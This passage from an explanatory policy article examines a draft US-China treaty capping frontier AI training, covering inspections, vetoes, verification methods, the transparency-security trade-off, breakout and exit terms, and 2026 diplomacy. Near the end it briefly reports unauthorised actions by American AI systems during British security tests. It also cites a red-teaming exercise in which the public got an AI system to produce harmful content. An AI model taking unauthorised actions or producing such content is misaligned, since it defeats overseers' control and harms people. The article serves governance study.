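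These checks would work best against large teams. A few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and the draft's compute limits might not constrain them either. The rules would also have drawbacks for the countries that obeyed them. In their 2026 version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the US lead, risking the exposure of secrets and creating some openings for authoritarian rule.

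### A council of two, each with a veto

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the coalition. Other states could join the treaty but could not vote on amendments. This would avoid much of the bargaining that slows large agreements. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

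The draft requires the Council to make decisions by consensus, including whether to approve a "challenge inspection" at a suspected site. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Iran nuclear deal's snapback clause, by contrast, no veto could stop sanctions from returning.

If the Council did approve an inspection, the suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers, who could seek asylum abroad. Both powers would keep using their own intelligence services.

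Disputes would begin more gently, with 36 hours for an accused party to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. These responses suit small excesses better than snapback suited an extra tonne of heavy water. But the two countries with the most advanced AI could veto any of the steps.

The draft allows "protective actions" against serious threats. A party with credible evidence that someone was breaking the limits to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It should normally try sanctions first, and it would have to explain the action publicly. The Council would review the action only afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

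A country considering breakout would have to take this threat seriously, but the threat would do much less to deter a training run 5 percent over the cap. If China vetoed a reprimand for such a run, the United States could impose its own sanctions, which it can do without a treaty, or use disproportionate force. Small violations by either of the two main powers would therefore remain hard to deter.

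### What inspectors could measure

In November 2026 a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and say that their maturity varies. The table draws mainly on Scher and colleagues and on an earlier review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

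| Method | What it shows | Maturity | Can it tell just below the cap from just above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How much training a site could do | Ready, if inspectors have access | Hardly at all |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large sites are and how busy they look | Ready for sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Poorly |
| Checked training records | What a declared run did | Needs further development and computers that both sides trust | Well, for declared runs |
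| Slow connections between chips | Whether the chips could train a model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment | It blocks large runs instead of measuring them |
| Devices built into or attached to chips | What each chip did, or which tasks it may do | Probably two to five years from strong security | Well in principle |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and plans | Ready | Only if the person knows the figures |

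An outside observer could not easily tell from a site's power use whether it had exceeded the training cap, or even be sure that its chips were training a model. Suppose a site runs 1,000 H100s at full power for just under 12 days. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed on useful work, they perform about 0.8 × 10^24 operations, which is legal. At 60 percent, they perform 1.2 × 10^24 and break the cap.

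Inspectors could measure the computation used in training much better if they had the training records. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (a value the model learns) for each token (a piece of text it trains on). A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^23 operations, 4 percent less than the cap. If inspectors could trust the parameter and token counts, they would have a far better measurement than seismologists had of Soviet tests.

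The developer's figures would have to be checked, because self-reporting does not replace external verification, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes. One check is to repeat part of a declared run and compare the results, but both sides have to trust the computers that do it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers and cross-check the results. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between chips to help show that the original work matched the declaration.

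An undeclared run is harder to detect because inspectors have to account for everything else the chips did. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete about 312 runs at the cap in a year. If records left 1 percent of its computing time unexplained, the site could have done three forbidden runs in that time. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent of the chips' time. Inspectors at large plutonium plants face the same problem.

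Slower connections between chips would reduce the need for such exact accounts. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so a tight limit on connection speed could make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. The limit would have to be much stricter than the one Nvidia designed the A800 to meet, since that chip could still train large models. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

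Devices that report or control what a chip does could eventually replace many inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these devices. Until the devices are secure against a government that owns the chips, the draft relies on inspectors on site and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

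The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, without speculative advances in technology. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, but say most of the methods they reviewed still need years of research. The two views are compatible, since inspectors with enough access can do by hand much of what the technology would later do automatically. The difficulty is getting two rivals to allow that much access.

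### When better monitoring reveals more

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to be confident the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. If the access one side needs for assurance would make the other too vulnerable, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer a limit.

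Suppose inspectors need to see 60 percent of what a data centre does before they can confirm compliance, but its owner would be in danger if they saw more than 40 percent. No inspection would satisfy both. If the owner found a way to hide its secrets, so that it could safely reveal 70 percent, the two sides could agree on any level from 60 to 70 percent.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's account to AI and argues that better monitoring can make the trade-off worse. Software that detects forbidden training can also reveal other things from the same data. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power data, satellite images and job advertisements, even a narrow report could reveal a rival's plans. Rivals could also store the data and analyse it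 later with better AI.

In the example above, better analysis might let inspectors confirm compliance after seeing only 50 percent of the activity. But if the same analysis made it dangerous for the owner to reveal more than 45 percent, the agreement would become impossible again. The result depends on which figure falls further, and the article doesn't show that the owner's limit usually does. Still, lost secrets would add to the cost of monitoring, and Gan's pause is already sensitive to that cost.

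The problem also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. AI falls between the two because a large data centre is easy to see but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips.

The article's remedy is "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors took away. Cryptography might help. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. This would protect the contents of a training run, but the pattern of many results over time might still be visible unless the parties reported less often and accepted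 slower detection.

The MIRI draft protects some secrets by barring inspectors from taking data out of a training site and allowing more automated checks at sensitive facilities. But the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Each country would also learn from the register exactly where the other's chips were. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly because they would be easier to watch and to strike in a crisis, so the register would also serve as a list of targets. Some governments might accept that vulnerability for the sake of deterrence, but it is the one Coe and Vaynman describe.

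### Could China enforce it, and could anyone stop a breakout?

Another objection is that China's regulators could not make Chinese companies comply with a treaty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that these regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply even national law consistently. But it adds that competence, transparency and oversight may be enough without full independence, and points to China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA carries out inspections alongside Chinese agencies.

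The example shows that Chinese officials can work with foreign inspectors. It is weaker evidence that they would cooperate on a limit China's leaders might want to evade, because the NPT lets China have nuclear weapons and inspectors are not there to stop it from building them. Weak enforcement is a problem in the US too, as its export agency's difficulties show. The draft would put inspectors from both powers at training sites, so that neither has to rely entirely on the other's regulators.

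A second objection is that a government could break the treaty openly. Because the draft leaves data centres running, their owner could start a forbidden training run immediately. At the draft's assumed speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days, which would leave very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept that if the chips and their factories were destroyed, a country would have to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding. But they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on strong monitoring and a willingness to act quickly.

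They also suggest stronger safeguards that the draft does not include. Each power could install switches that could permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either measure would make breakout harder, but a government would have to accept that a rival could shut down its AI during an unrelated crisis.

### How would a limit end?

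A country could leave the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This is meant to prevent a country from leaving the way North Korea left the NPT. The departing country would also remain subject to protective actions. A government set on racing would have little reason to comply, so these terms would work only if other countries could enforce them.

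The treaty has no end date. Its authors suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, experts agree that their methods work, and states can prevent misuse. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at such conditions in more detail. None of the earlier treaties it surveyed, including the naval, nuclear, biological and ozone agreements, specified what would show that its restrictions were no longer needed.

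If the treaty's limits ended when models passed a safety test, companies would have a strong reason to pass it whether or not their models were safe. In one experiment the paper describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An exit condition based on the testers' result would have lifted the limits too early.

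A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Lifting the limits after a period without accidents might not work either, because restricted models could be safe while more powerful ones were not. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause accidents on purpose.

The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice, rather than the 12 months in the MIRI draft. The shorter period is based on the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, which is about four months. It would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up, but also give them less warning of one another's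 departure.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safety talks between their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to the dialogue, that Washington had also announced a channel for AI incidents, and that the next exchange was due by November. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits training compute.

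The talks could still prepare for a limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and develop ways to verify compliance. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

Some Chinese experts are also interested. CISS at Tsinghua University sees signs that the two countries are converging on the importance of AI safety. Its researcher Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points to unauthorised actions by American AI systems during British security tests. But supporting AI safety in general is much easier than granting access to a data centre.

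The main recent step within the United States is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. It is not legally enforceable.
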